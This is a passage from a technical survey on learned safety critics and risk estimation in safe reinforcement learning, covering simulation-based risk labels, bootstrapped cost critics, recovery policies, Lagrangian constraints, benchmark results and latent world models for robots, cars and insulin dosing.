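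The 5.4-point difference between the two is probably not due to chance, because sampling error over 2,048 scenes is only about one point for each figure. The cause is less clear. The two guardians reached the goal about equally often, but the critic's scenes ended more often with the car standing still. The critic's guardian in effect turned some collisions into stops, so its hard braking, rather than its risk estimate, may explain part of the difference.

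The simulation also kept running while each guardian computed. This is realistic, since a real car keeps moving while its software runs, but it penalises the barrier-function guardian, which solves an optimisation problem at every step. The ranking might change if the code were faster or the simulation paused during computation, but Allen and colleagues did not test this.

The reachability guardian's result is weak evidence about reachability as a method. The software could handle only one obstacle, so this guardian was tested on different and presumably easier scenes, with no figure for an inactive guardian in those scenes for comparison. Solving the equation took up to two minutes before each run, and looking up a value and its gradient then took 344 milliseconds on average. The guardian intervened in fewer than 1% of steps because the car had usually crashed by the time it had an answer.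 Networks trained on the reachability equation, such as those of Feng and colleagues, would not have this delay. The experiment does support the view that a rough estimate can be more useful than an exact one that arrives too late.

### Whose risk the label measures

The labels in this experiment give the collision risk for a car with random controls, but neither the reckless driver nor the braking guardian drives randomly. In a narrow street, most random control sequences hit a wall, so the label is high even though an ordinary driver would be safe. On an open road with one obstacle straight ahead, many random sequences swerve past it, so the label is moderate even though a driver who ignores obstacles will hit it.

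The label is easier to interpret as a measure of the room left for escape. Any value below 1 means that at least one sampled sequence avoided a collision for the four seconds simulated, and 0.98 means that about one in fifty did. But the guardian has only one manoeuvre, and the label does not indicate whether that manoeuvre is among the successful ones. The threshold of 0.85 therefore does not directly correspond to a probability that the guardian will fail, and engineers have to find a good value by trial.

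The obvious remedy is to run the simulator with the controller that will take over. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this for emergency stops in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*. A humanoid robot would fall over if its power were cut, so it has to run a fallback controller that brings it to a stable standing posture. This does not work from every state. They recorded states while the robot carried objects between two stations, then started the simulator from each state and ran the fallback controller. They labelled a state safe if the robot reached the posture in time without falling, colliding or violating a joint limit. The learned monitor therefore predicts whether the robot could stop safely if someone pressed the emergency button now.

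On five new runs of the real robot, the network correctly classified 94.1% of the unsafe states but only 70.0% of the safe ones. A robot that stopped at every warning would therefore often stop unnecessarily.

Uniform sampling wastes most labels on states that are obviously safe, so after each round of training Sun and colleagues labelled more densely wherever the network's errors were largest. In simulation, a network trained on 7,339 labels chosen this way identified 87.9% of the unsafe states, compared with 78.3% for one trained on 7,212 uniformly sampled labels. Uniform sampling needed 12,564 labels to reach 89.2%.

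The targeted method's advantage is smaller than the comparison at equal label counts suggests. Its labels came from 54 recorded runs and the 7,212 uniform labels from 30, so the targeted labels covered more varied situations. With 30 runs each, the targeted method identified 73.5% of the unsafe states using 4,332 labels, and the uniform method identified 78.3% using 7,212. The targeted method saves simulation time, but these figures do not show that it identifies more unsafe states given the same set of runs.

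### Noise in the labels

A risk label is an estimate too. Suppose the true probability of failure from a state is $p$ and engineers run $n$ independent simulations. Each outcome is 1 or 0 with variance $p(1-p)$, so the average has the standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

At $p=0.5$, this is 0.088 for 32 runs and 0.016 for 1,024 runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

The tree of Allen and colleagues has up to 1,024 end points, but they are not independent, because each group of 32 shares its first two seconds. Let $q$ be the probability of failure given what happened in those two seconds. The variance of the label is then

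$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{32}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{1024}.$$

If the first two seconds fully determine the outcome, $q$ is always 0 or 1, the second term vanishes, and the label is only as accurate as one from 32 independent runs. If they have no effect on the outcome, the first term vanishes and the label is as accurate as one from 1,024 runs. A fast car near a wall is probably closer to the first case. The second layer mostly extends the time horizon.

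This noise has a mean of zero, so a network trained on many similar states averages it out. Sun and colleagues use only one run per state, with a label of 0 or 1, since training with cross-entropy still moves the network's output towards the true probability. For a fixed number of simulations, labelling many states once is usually better than labelling a few states many times, because the noise averages out equally well and the data cover more situations.

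On the test set, the measured squared error is the critic's true squared error plus the variance of the labels, so a perfect critic tested on single runs from states with $p=0.5$ would have a squared error of 0.25. A useful test therefore needs labels that are each averaged over many runs.

There is also a catch in the way Sun and colleagues train their network. They give the rarer unsafe labels more weight, and the network then no longer converges to the true probability. If $p$ is the probability that a stop fails and an unsafe label counts $w$ times as much as a safe one, the best output is

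$$\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

About 30% of their labelled states are unsafe, so balancing the two groups requires $w\approx 2.3$, and a state with a true risk of 0.3 receives an estimate of 0.5. Engineers can reverse this distortion with the formula or choose the threshold by experiment, as Sun and colleagues do. Labelling more states in a difficult region does not cause the same distortion, as long as the choice of what to label depends on the state and not on the outcome.

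### The limited horizon

Stopping the simulation early causes another error in the label, which more runs do not reduce. Allen and colleagues define risk over an unlimited future but simulate four seconds. A car that slides on ice towards a barrier five seconds away has a true risk of 1 and a label of 0. Stopping early lowers the expected label by the probability that the first failure comes after the simulation ends. For a machine that fails with a probability of 1% in each second, a four-second label is 0.04, while the risk over a minute is 0.45.

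A longer horizon is not always better. With an unlimited horizon, nearly every label for a randomly controlled car in a maze would be 1. The same problem led Fontanari and colleagues to give their task an end point. But the horizon should at least cover the time the machine needs to reach safety. Sun and colleagues' task ends naturally at the standing posture, so a successful run includes the whole stop.

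### Failure probability from a belief

Engineers can avoid both random control and early stopping by labelling complete runs of the policy they are training. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian et al., 2024) does this for tasks with hidden state. The agent keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and updates it after each observation. The network takes a summary of the belief, such as its mean and standard deviation, and outputs the expected reward, a recommended action and the probability of failure. The label for the failure probability is 1 if a failure occurs at that step or later in the run and 0 otherwise, and the loss is cross-entropy. The simulator uses the true state to check whether a failure has occurred.

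The agent does not act on the network alone. Before every action it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and uses the network to evaluate the positions where the search stops. If $p$ is the risk of the next step and $p'$ the network's estimate for what follows, the search combines them as

$$p+\delta(1-p)\,p',$$

where $\delta$ is a discount. With $\delta=1$, this is exact if the two failures are independent. Under hidden state they often are not. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a hidden fault that would cause a failure both now and later, and the belief does not change in between. The formula gives 0.75, but the true probability is 0.5.

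After each round of training, Moss and colleagues collect new runs with the improved policy, so the labels reflect its current behaviour. They tested the method on three simulated tasks, with 100 episodes each. In the first, an agent must find its position from noisy observations and stop at a target. In the second, an aircraft must avoid an intruder, and in the third, an operator must inject carbon dioxide underground without a leak. The permitted failure probabilities were 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05, and the measured ones were 0.01, 0.00 and 0.05. A hundred episodes are too few to confirm a limit of 1%, since a system with a true failure rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure.

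The failure estimate was not enough by itself. When the agent looked one step ahead and chose the action with the lowest predicted failure probability, it failed in 80% of the localisation episodes. It never failed in the other two tasks, but its reward was poor in both and zero in the storage task. The localisation failures probably occurred partly because the labels describe the policy that collected the data, and an agent that minimises the estimate follows a different policy.

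A fixed limit on the estimate also did badly, with failure rates of 66% in the localisation task and 69% in the storage task. If the limit rules out every action, the search has no basis for choosing between them. Moss and colleagues therefore raise the limit when the explored actions exceed it, lower it when they do not, and keep it within the range of the estimates so that at least one action remains. This works in their experiments, but the agent may take an action whose estimated risk is above the permitted level. To update the belief, the method also needs a sensor model, which is hard to obtain for a camera.

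### Predicting when the failure comes

A single probability of harm does not distinguish a near danger from a distant one. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, train a network to predict how many steps remain until the next harmful state. After each episode, they label every state with the number of actions the agent took to get from that state to the next harmful one. If the episode contained no harm, every state receives the maximum, which is 80 steps in two navigation tasks and 40 elsewhere. They divide this range into bins of four steps, and the network outputs a probability for each bin.

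This output gives the probability $S_t$ that harm first occurs in $t$ steps, for each $t$ in the horizon, which is more information than the quantities it could replace contain. Summing $S_t$ over the horizon gives the failure probability, and summing $\gamma^t S_t$ gives its discounted version. The output therefore differs between a certain but distant crash and a small chance of an immediate one, even when their discounted values are almost equal.

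Mani and colleagues add the prediction to the policy's input rather than using it to block actions. Their reason is that agents penalized heavily early in training often become too cautious to learn the task. In a small grid world surrounded by water, an ordinary agent learned to move back and forth near its starting point. An agent that also received the true distance to the water explored farther and learned to reach the goal.

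The learned prediction again mainly improved task performance. Mani and colleagues added it to Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that limits each policy update to respect the cost budget. On a Safety Gym navigation task, the reward rose from 6.25 to 11.63, while the cost per 1,000 training steps fell only from 16.1 to 14.9. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, drops during training fell from 6,667 to 4,797. Adding a single failure estimate instead of the distribution did not help, presumably because the algorithm's own cost critic already provided that information.

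The labels have two weaknesses. First, a state five steps before the end of a harmless episode is labelled safe for 80 steps, although the agent observed only five. Second, Mani and colleagues acknowledge that the network rates a state as safe if harm is unavoidable but lies beyond the horizon, as at the start of a long one-way track to a harmful state. They consider such cases untypical of robots. In one driving task, performance stopped improving at a horizon of about 50 steps, which supports their view for that task.

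### Rating each candidate action

The critics described so far rate a state or a belief, but a controller that must choose between actions needs an estimate for each action. In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a network that takes recent history and a proposed action and predicts how likely or how severe a violation will be in the near future. Their main application is insulin dosing for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The controller receives a glucose reading every three minutes but does not observe meals or the delayed effect of earlier doses. It uses the last eight steps, or 24 minutes, instead of a belief.

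The controller discards every dose with a predicted risk $\hat\rho$ above 0.25. If none remains, it takes the dose with the lowest predicted risk. Otherwise it compares the remaining doses with the help of five separately trained reward critics. If $Q^+$ is the highest of their five estimates and $Q^-$ the lowest, the value of a dose is

$$Q^{\text{gate}}=(1-\hat\rho)\,Q^+ +\hat\rho\,Q^- .$$

With $Q^+=10$, $Q^-=4$ and $\hat\rho=0.2$, the value is 8.8. The lowest estimate, $Q^-$, never gets more than a quarter of the weight because the controller has already discarded any riskier dose. The hard threshold therefore probably contributes more to safety than the weighting.

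Over 14 simulated days, ten virtual adults spent 82.0% of the time in the target glucose range under the new controller, compared with 77.3% under a standard reinforcement learning algorithm without constraints and 74.4% under a planner that maintains a belief. The new controller needed 4.4 milliseconds per decision and the planner 61.9. However, the adults spent 4.2% of the time with dangerously low glucose, which the method is supposed to prevent, compared with 2.2% under the unconstrained algorithm.

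It is also difficult to tell how much the risk predictor contributed, because Liu and colleagues added fixed rules that withhold insulin when glucose is low or falling, and a rule-based teacher chose the doses early in training. They measured the predictor's mean absolute error, 0.0055, against the controller's own risk formula applied to the next glucose reading. The low error shows that the network forecasts the next reading well, but not that a score of 0.25 corresponds to a 25% chance of harm. The score exceeded 0.25 at almost half of all steps, so it is better understood as a measure of the severity of harm than of its frequency.

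On two Safety Gym tasks, the method had the highest ratio of reward to cost among the algorithms compared. It reduced the average cost from 109.87 to 36.93 in one task and from 278.48 to 106.47 in the other, but both reduced costs are still above the usual budget of 25. Several other algorithms had lower costs in each task but earned less reward.

Liu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent outcomes can stray from its mean, to argue that the predictor's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ training samples. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, the inequality requires about 18,400 outcomes. These must all come from the same history and action, but in continuous data each history occurs about once. The result for a network therefore also depends on their stated assumption that the error shrinks uniformly over all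 histories and actions.

Simulated outcomes are not always available in such numbers, and some researchers use cruder labels. *ReAP* (2026) describes a monitor for robot arms that predicts the risk of the next few planned actions from camera images. Its training labels require only the final result of each run. Every step of a successful run has the target 0, and in a failed run the target rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Nobody has to identify when a run started to go wrong, but the output is no longer a probability of failure. If 40% of the runs that pass through a certain situation fail, and the situation always occurs halfway through, the best prediction is 0.2 rather than 0.4.

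## Learning the risk from trial and error without a dynamics model

Most safety critics learn from the agent's own trials. The engineer supplies only a signal that marks failure, such as a fallen robot or a dropped object, and doesn't have to write equations of motion or a signed margin. Bootstrapping spreads this information to the situations that lead up to the failure. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) justifies learning a critic in this setting on the grounds that a state can satisfy every constraint now even though the current policy will violate one later. Without the dynamics, the agent has no other way to tell such states from those that will stay safe.

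Bootstrapping obtains a training target from every recorded step instead of from many simulated continuations, and its estimate has no fixed cut-off. The method does not require a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, so training can continue on a real robot. The estimate describes the policy in use and changes along with it, whereas Allen and colleagues' labels describe random controls. The main disadvantage is that the agent has to fail, probably many times, before the critic can learn to predict failure.

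The approach has early precedents. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) defined risk as the probability of entering an error state, learned it as a second value function, and adjusted the relative weight of reward and risk to meet a threshold. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) learned a safety function from exploration data on a simulated gas turbine and added a backup policy to return the turbine from critical states to safe ones.

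### The training target

The critic estimates $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected value of $\gamma^\tau$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps until the first failure and the term is 0 if none occurs. If $s_t$ is itself a failure state, $\tau=0$ and the value is 1. Otherwise at least one step passes first, so $\gamma^\tau=\gamma\cdot\gamma^{\tau'}$, where $\tau'$ is the count from the next state. With $c_t=1$ in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, one equation covers both cases:

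$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q^\pi(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

The agent cannot compute this expectation, but every recorded transition contains one sample of it. A network with weights $\psi$ therefore minimises

$$J(\psi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_\psi(s_t,a_t)-c_t-(1-c_t)\,\gamma\, Q_{\bar\psi}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar\psi$ are the weights of the slowly updated second copy. With enough data, the fitted values satisfy the equation on average, although a single transition may be far off.

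The loss leaves open which policy supplies the next action $a_{t+1}$. This choice can change the estimate a great deal.

### Whose future the critic describes

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) addressed this choice with a method called SQRL, short for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning. The agent first learns a policy and a critic on a simpler task in a setting where failure is tolerable, such as a simulator. It then learns the real task, with the critic restricting its actions from the start.

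The agent needs varied experience in the first phase, including failures, so Srinivasan and colleagues use soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards randomness in the agent's actions. However, the early data come from a nearly random policy, which distorts the critic. Suppose a robot takes a careful step near a ledge, after which it falls 40% of the time under a random policy and 2% under a cautious one. If each policy accounts for half of the recorded visits, the critic's estimate for the step is 21% (ignoring the discount). A threshold of 10% would forbid this safe step because the estimate includes falls caused by the random actions that followed it.

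Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on the future of a policy that the critic itself restricts. For a threshold $\epsilon$, this masked policy is

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } Q_\psi(s,a)\le\epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Consider a driver who goes straight with probability 0.5, turns left with probability 0.3 and brakes with probability 0.2, where the estimated risks are 0.30, 0.04 and 0.01. A risk threshold of 0.1 rules out going straight, so the driver now turns left with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4. After each round of policy training, the agent collects a few new runs with the masked policy and stores them in a small separate buffer for the critic.

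The definition is circular, because the critic estimates the risk of a policy that depends on the critic. A critic that overestimates risk can also keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct the estimate. During pre-training, Srinivasan and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing actions with an estimated risk just below the threshold. The new data then come mostly from the border between accepted and rejected actions, where errors matter most.

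The masked policy provably keeps its discounted failure probability at or below $\epsilon$ throughout the second phase. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that the pre-training data cover everything the agent meets later, and that every safe state offers an action leading to another safe state. A car moving fast just short of a wall has no such action, so the proof excludes the states where a filter is most likely to act too late.

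The experiments, all in simulation, did not rely on these assumptions. In a navigation task, the agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a long way around, while noise disturbed its movements. With SQRL, it fell into the lava in about 1% of cases while learning. In a second task, a four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second learned to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. In a third task, a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom had to rotate a cube. The hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method tested, but it learned the rotation better with plain SAC.

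These rates cover only the second phase and exclude failures during pre-training. That is reasonable if pre-training takes place in a simulator, but it means the critic reduced the number of dangerous failures, not necessarily the total. The threshold also controlled how cautious the agent was. In the navigation task, the agent took the long way around the pits at a threshold of 0.05 and went straight between them at 0.2.

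### Masking, recovery and penalties

Masking can only select from actions the policy proposes. SQRL samples candidate actions from the policy, removes the risky ones and picks from the rest. If the policy gives safe actions a total probability of 1%, a sample of 100 candidates contains no safe action 37% of the time. When this happens, the agent takes the candidate with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, this action typically steadied the robot but limited its reward for the rest of the episode.

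Thananjeyan and colleagues instead hand control to a second policy in *Recovery RL*. The task policy $\pi_{\text{task}}$ learns only from the reward, and the recovery policy $\pi_{\text{rec}}$ learns only to lower the critic's estimate. At each step, the agent executes

$$a_t=\begin{cases}a^{\text{task}}_t & \text{if } Q_\psi(s_t,a^{\text{task}}_t)\le\epsilon,\\ a^{\text{rec}}_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

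The critic describes this combined behaviour. An action therefore counts as risky only if the machine would probably fail even with recovery available afterwards.

Handing control to the recovery policy creates a problem for training the task policy. If the task policy proposes driving forward and the recovery policy brakes, recording the braking action teaches the task policy nothing about the result of its own proposal, and it may keep repeating it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

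Both the critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded examples of violations, which an operator can produce by steering the robot towards obstacles. In a task where a robot arm pulled out one block without toppling the others, 1,000 recorded transitions were enough for good performance. Skipping this initial training hurt performance much more than stopping all later updates, so most of the critic's useful training came from the recordings.

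Thananjeyan and colleagues gave the same pretrained critic to four other methods, including SQRL and a Lagrangian penalty, so the comparison mainly tests how to use the critic's risk estimate. They measured the ratio of successes to violations, adding 1 to each count. In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a surgical robot that avoided obstacles using an overhead camera, it was 3 times as high, though each method had only three runs. The ratio is very sensitive to small changes when violations are few. With 100 successes, for example, reducing violations from nine to four doubles it.

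The evidence for a purely model-free version is weaker. It did well in the navigation tasks, but in the block tasks the method had a large advantage only when the recovery policy planned with a learned dynamics model. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic. They also found that in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. This means the critic had usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy either took over too late or was not good enough to prevent the violation.

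Another option is to leave the agent's actions alone and add the estimated cost to the policy's objective. The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]-d\big),$$

where $R$ is the return, $C$ the cost return and $d$ the budget. Training alternates between two steps. The policy moves towards actions with a high value of $Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)$, where $Q_r$ is the reward critic and $Q_c$ the cost critic. The multiplier then follows the measured average cost $\hat C$ with a step size $\eta$:

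$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat C-d)\big\}.$$

With a cost budget of $d=25$ and a step size of $\eta=0.01$, an average cost of 60 raises the penalty weight $\lambda$ by 0.35, and an average cost of 10 lowers it by 0.15. The designer does not have to guess the penalty, because $\lambda$ settles where the average cost meets the budget, or falls to 0 if the cost stays below the budget without a penalty.

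This method needs no filter after training, but it gives the weakest protection during training. The multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the budget, and it can overshoot and oscillate. The multiplier is also the same in every state, so the policy can offset harm in some states with caution in others. Training a policy to lower a noisy risk estimate also favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates, and this affects recovery policies too.

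Engineers can combine these uses. In its second phase, SQRL uses a Lagrangian penalty alongside the mask, so the policy gradually stops proposing actions that the mask would reject. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a critic that predicts safety over a fixed number of steps and a filter that modifies the proposed action instead of discarding it. Because the filter is differentiable, training can account for how changing the proposed action would change the executed one.

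*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) trains a critic to predict the whole distribution of the cost return and updates the multiplier using the average over the worst outcomes instead of the overall average. If a policy spends 100 steps in a hazard zone in one episode out of 100 and is otherwise harmless, its average cost is 1, but its average over the worst tenth of episodes is 10. With a budget of 5, the ordinary update would lower the multiplier, while the tail-based update would raise it.

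### A learned critic against a measured distance

A robot that knew its exact distance to the nearest obstacle might not need a learned critic. Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023) tested this in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated robot that drives to a goal among pillars. Their method, TU-Recovery, first trains a critic on the experience of a random policy, using the training target derived above. It then trains a recovery policy to lower the critic's estimate, and finally a task policy with the same handover rule as Recovery RL.

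They compared this critic with the true distance to the nearest pillar, which a robot would not normally know, and with the critic of a recovery policy trained directly to minimise the discounted cost. The random policy's critic led to the highest reward and the lowest cost. The distance came second on both measures, ahead of the recovery policy's critic.

Wang, Yuan and Ren attribute the first result to the critics' inputs. The distance depends only on the state, so a robot one metre from a pillar gets the same score whether the proposed action moves it towards the pillar or away. The learned critic also receives the proposed action, so it can tell the two apart. This explanation is plausible, and the extra input is an advantage for a filter, which has to judge actions.

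But the action input cannot be the whole explanation, because the directly trained critic also has it and did worst. In a map of the estimates around an obstacle, the random policy's critic gave estimates that fell evenly with distance, but the directly trained critic did not. A policy that learns to avoid pillars soon stops visiting them, so its critic probably had too little data from dangerous places. The distance measure also ignores speed, and a handcrafted formula that included speed and direction, such as the barrier function for a braking car, would have been a stronger baseline. Each critic also had its own recovery policy, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the quality of the estimates.

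Differences between the tasks probably explain why a random policy's critic succeeded even though Srinivasan and colleagues avoid random-policy data because it makes cautious actions look risky. A robot that drives at random hits a pillar mainly when it is already close to one, so its failure probability is a useful graded measure of danger. A legged robot that moves its joints at random soon falls from almost any posture, so a critic trained on that data would rate nearly everything as unsafe.

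The two policies in TU-Recovery can also conflict. If a pillar stands directly between the robot and its target, the task policy drives the robot forward, the recovery policy drives it back, and the robot can oscillate at the edge of the recovery zone indefinitely. This sometimes happened even after training had converged. Wang, Yuan and Ren added a reward that grows with the estimated risk and with the agreement between the two proposed actions, so that the task policy learns to recover by itself.

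They then switched off the recovery policy and tested the task policies alone. An agent trained without any protection had a reward of 22.1 and a cost of 15.8. The task policy trained with TU-Recovery had a reward of 23.7 and a cost of 8.0, and the better of two versions of the extra reward reduced the cost to 4.3 at a reward of 22.2. The task policy had therefore learned some of the caution. During training, however, the extra reward alone did not keep the robot safe, and handing control to the recovery policy was still necessary.

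### Benchmark results in 2026

Model-free constrained methods have improved considerably since these experiments. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, compared their method, UCP, with several established ones on Safety-Gymnasium at the usual cost limit of 25. UCP is a Lagrangian version of SAC with critics that predict whole distributions. The policy also receives the budget it has left, and the constraint applies only to the excess over the budget $b$. With $n$ measured episodes of cost $C_i$, the multiplier update becomes

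$$\lambda_b\leftarrow\max\Big\{0,\ \lambda_b+\eta\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{0,\,C_i-b\}-\varepsilon\Big)\Big\}.$$

A low-cost episode can therefore no longer offset a high-cost one. The excess is never negative, so without the small tolerance $\varepsilon$ the multiplier could rise but never fall. In one task with a budget of 0, a tolerance of 0.0001 raised the reward from 13.3 to 28.4, while the cost rose from 0.8 to 1.8.

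The table gives the average reward for five navigation tasks, with the average cost in brackets. The third column shows results for a simplified UCP that limits the average cost and does not track the remaining budget. The last three columns show results for standard algorithms combined with the Lagrangian method.

| Task | UCP | Simplified UCP | PPO | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.4 (12.0) | 28.5 (26.2) | 16.0 (21.1) | 16.5 (24.2) | 20.9 (29.8) |
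| CarGoal1 | 33.3 (11.0) | 36.7 (19.2) | 14.8 (22.6) | 15.4 (31.7) | 16.6 (27.6) |
| CarGoal2 | 12.5 (17.2) | 21.1 (29.7) | 1.5 (28.9) | 3.3 (29.2) | 2.9 (30.4) |
| CarButton1 | 6.4 (15.4) | 9.6 (25.9) | 0.1 (41.3) | 1.8 (28.9) | 1.4 (31.6) |
| CarPush1 | 11.3 (9.4) | 13.9 (25.3) | 0.4 (24.5) | 1.0 (20.0) | 0.8 (18.2) |

UCP earned more reward than every established method in all sixteen navigation tasks and kept the average cost below 25. On CarGoal1, where a simulated car drives to successive goals, Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that the best earlier rewards within the cost budget were 22.09 for a model-free method and 29.08 for one that plans with a learned dynamics model. UCP, which has no dynamics model, earned 33.3, more than either, so a method does not need one to do well on this task.

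Most of the improvement in reward remains without the new constraint. The simplified version, an ordinary Lagrangian method, earned more than twice as much reward on CarGoal1 as the PPO, SAC and TD3 versions in the table, at an average cost within the limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires attribute part of the gap to standard techniques that the established methods lacked, including the distributional critic and a target that adds up ten recorded steps before relying on the network's estimate, so that information about a cost travels back ten steps at a time instead of one. They did not test these two separately, but the result suggests that poorly trained critics, rather than the Lagrangian method itself, limited many earlier results.

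The new constraint mainly makes individual episodes more reliable. In CarGoal1, an otherwise identical variant of UCP that limits the average cost exceeded the budget in 36.4% of episodes, and those episodes had an average cost of 46.0. UCP exceeded the budget in 9.4% of episodes, with an average cost of 31.4 in those episodes, and its reward was only slightly lower (33.3 compared with 34.0).

These figures do not measure the critics' accuracy, and a policy can meet its budget even with a poor cost estimate if the multiplier corrects for it. At an average cost of 11, the car also still enters hazards in many episodes. Because the policy accepts different budgets without retraining, Moghimi and Ávila Pires also ran it with a budget of 0. On CarGoal1 it still earned a reward of 26.2 at a cost of 1.5. On the harder CarGoal2 the reward fell from 12.5 to 3.5, and on CarButton1 it fell from 6.4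 to 0.1, yet the agent still incurred costs of about 3 in both tasks.

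## Learning a latent dynamics model first

Critics without a dynamics model learn about a failure only after the agent has failed, and their accuracy is limited by the information in their input. A robot that has just driven past a pillar no longer sees it in its camera image, so the same image can come before a safe turn or a collision. The robot can tell these cases apart only if it remembers the pillar. Hogewind and colleagues therefore infer a latent state from past observations and actions, and train the critic on that state instead of on single images.

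A model that predicts the effects of actions can generate sequences of steps, called imagined trajectories, that include failures the real machine never has to go through. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) trains on about 12 million generated steps for every real episode of 1,000 steps. The training data must still contain some real failures, since the model can only predict outcomes that resemble its data.

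### The parts of the model

A latent dynamics model for safety usually has five parts, all of them neural networks.

| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, $q(z_{t+1}\mid o_{t+1},z_t,a_t)$ | last latent state, last action, new observation | new latent state |
| Transition, $p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)$ | last latent state, last action | prediction of the new latent state |
| Observation decoder, $p(o_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1})$ | latent state | reconstructed observation |
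| Reward head, $p(r_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1})$ | latent state | predicted reward |
| Cost head, $p(c_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1})$ | latent state | predicted constraint cost |

While the machine operates, the encoder updates the latent state after every observation, so the latent state can carry information from much earlier images. An imagined trajectory has no observations, so the transition model alone advances the latent state, and the heads predict the reward and cost at each step.

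Hogewind and colleagues train all the parts together on recorded sequences by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\sum_t\Big[-\log p(o_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1})-\log p(r_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1})-\log p(c_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_{t+1}\mid o_{t+1},z_t,a_t)\,\big\|\,p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The observation term penalises poor reconstructions, which forces the latent state to retain what the image shows. If the decoder outputs a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, this term is the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. The observation term provides a training signal at every step, even when the agent receives no reward and causes no harm. The reward term similarly penalises poor predictions of the reward.

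The cost term makes the latent state retain what matters for safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can predict the same reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. For example, a dry road and an icy road may lead to the same destination. When the cost is 0 or 1, the cost head outputs the Bernoulli probability of a violation, and the cost term is the cross-entropy.

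The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. Here it compares the encoder's distribution, which uses the new observation, with the transition's, which does not. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the two differ sharply and the penalty is large. Over many such sequences, the transition learns to give some probability to a pedestrian behind a van. The term also keeps the latent states in imagined trajectories similar to those the encoder produces, which the heads were trained on.

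An image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours contributes 12,288 squared errors to the loss, while the cost contributes one number. With $\sigma^2=0.4$, reducing the average squared error by 0.001 lowers the loss by about 15, whereas giving a collision a probability of only 1% just before it happens raises it by 4.6. Training may therefore make the model represent the background better and a small hazard worse. Hogewind and colleagues found that a variance of 0.4 worked better than the low values usual for this kind of model. They suspect this is because successive images in their tasks differ so much, but a higher variance also gives the cost more relative weight.

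### Using the model only for the critic's input

Safe SLAC (Hogewind et al.) uses its latent dynamics model only to produce latent states. The agent first takes 60,000 steps with random actions, and the model trains on this data for 30,000 updates. The agent then alternates between collecting experience and updating the model, the policy and the critics. For each update, it draws recorded ten-step sequences, which the encoder turns into latent states of 232 numbers each. The cost critic bootstraps on these latent states as an ordinary critic would on true states.

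The discount factor is 0.995 for costs and 0.99 for rewards, so a cost 200 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, while a reward equally far away keeps 13%. The policy maximises reward with a Lagrangian penalty on the critic's cost estimate. The multiplier update uses measured costs because the critic was too biased for that purpose.

Safe SLAC's critic learns only from real transitions, so the method addresses the hidden state, but the agent still has to violate constraints before the critic can learn to predict violations. Safe SLAC is simpler and faster than the method of As and colleagues. Training on one task took 10 hours and 14 minutes, compared with 13 hours and 20 minutes for their method on the same hardware.

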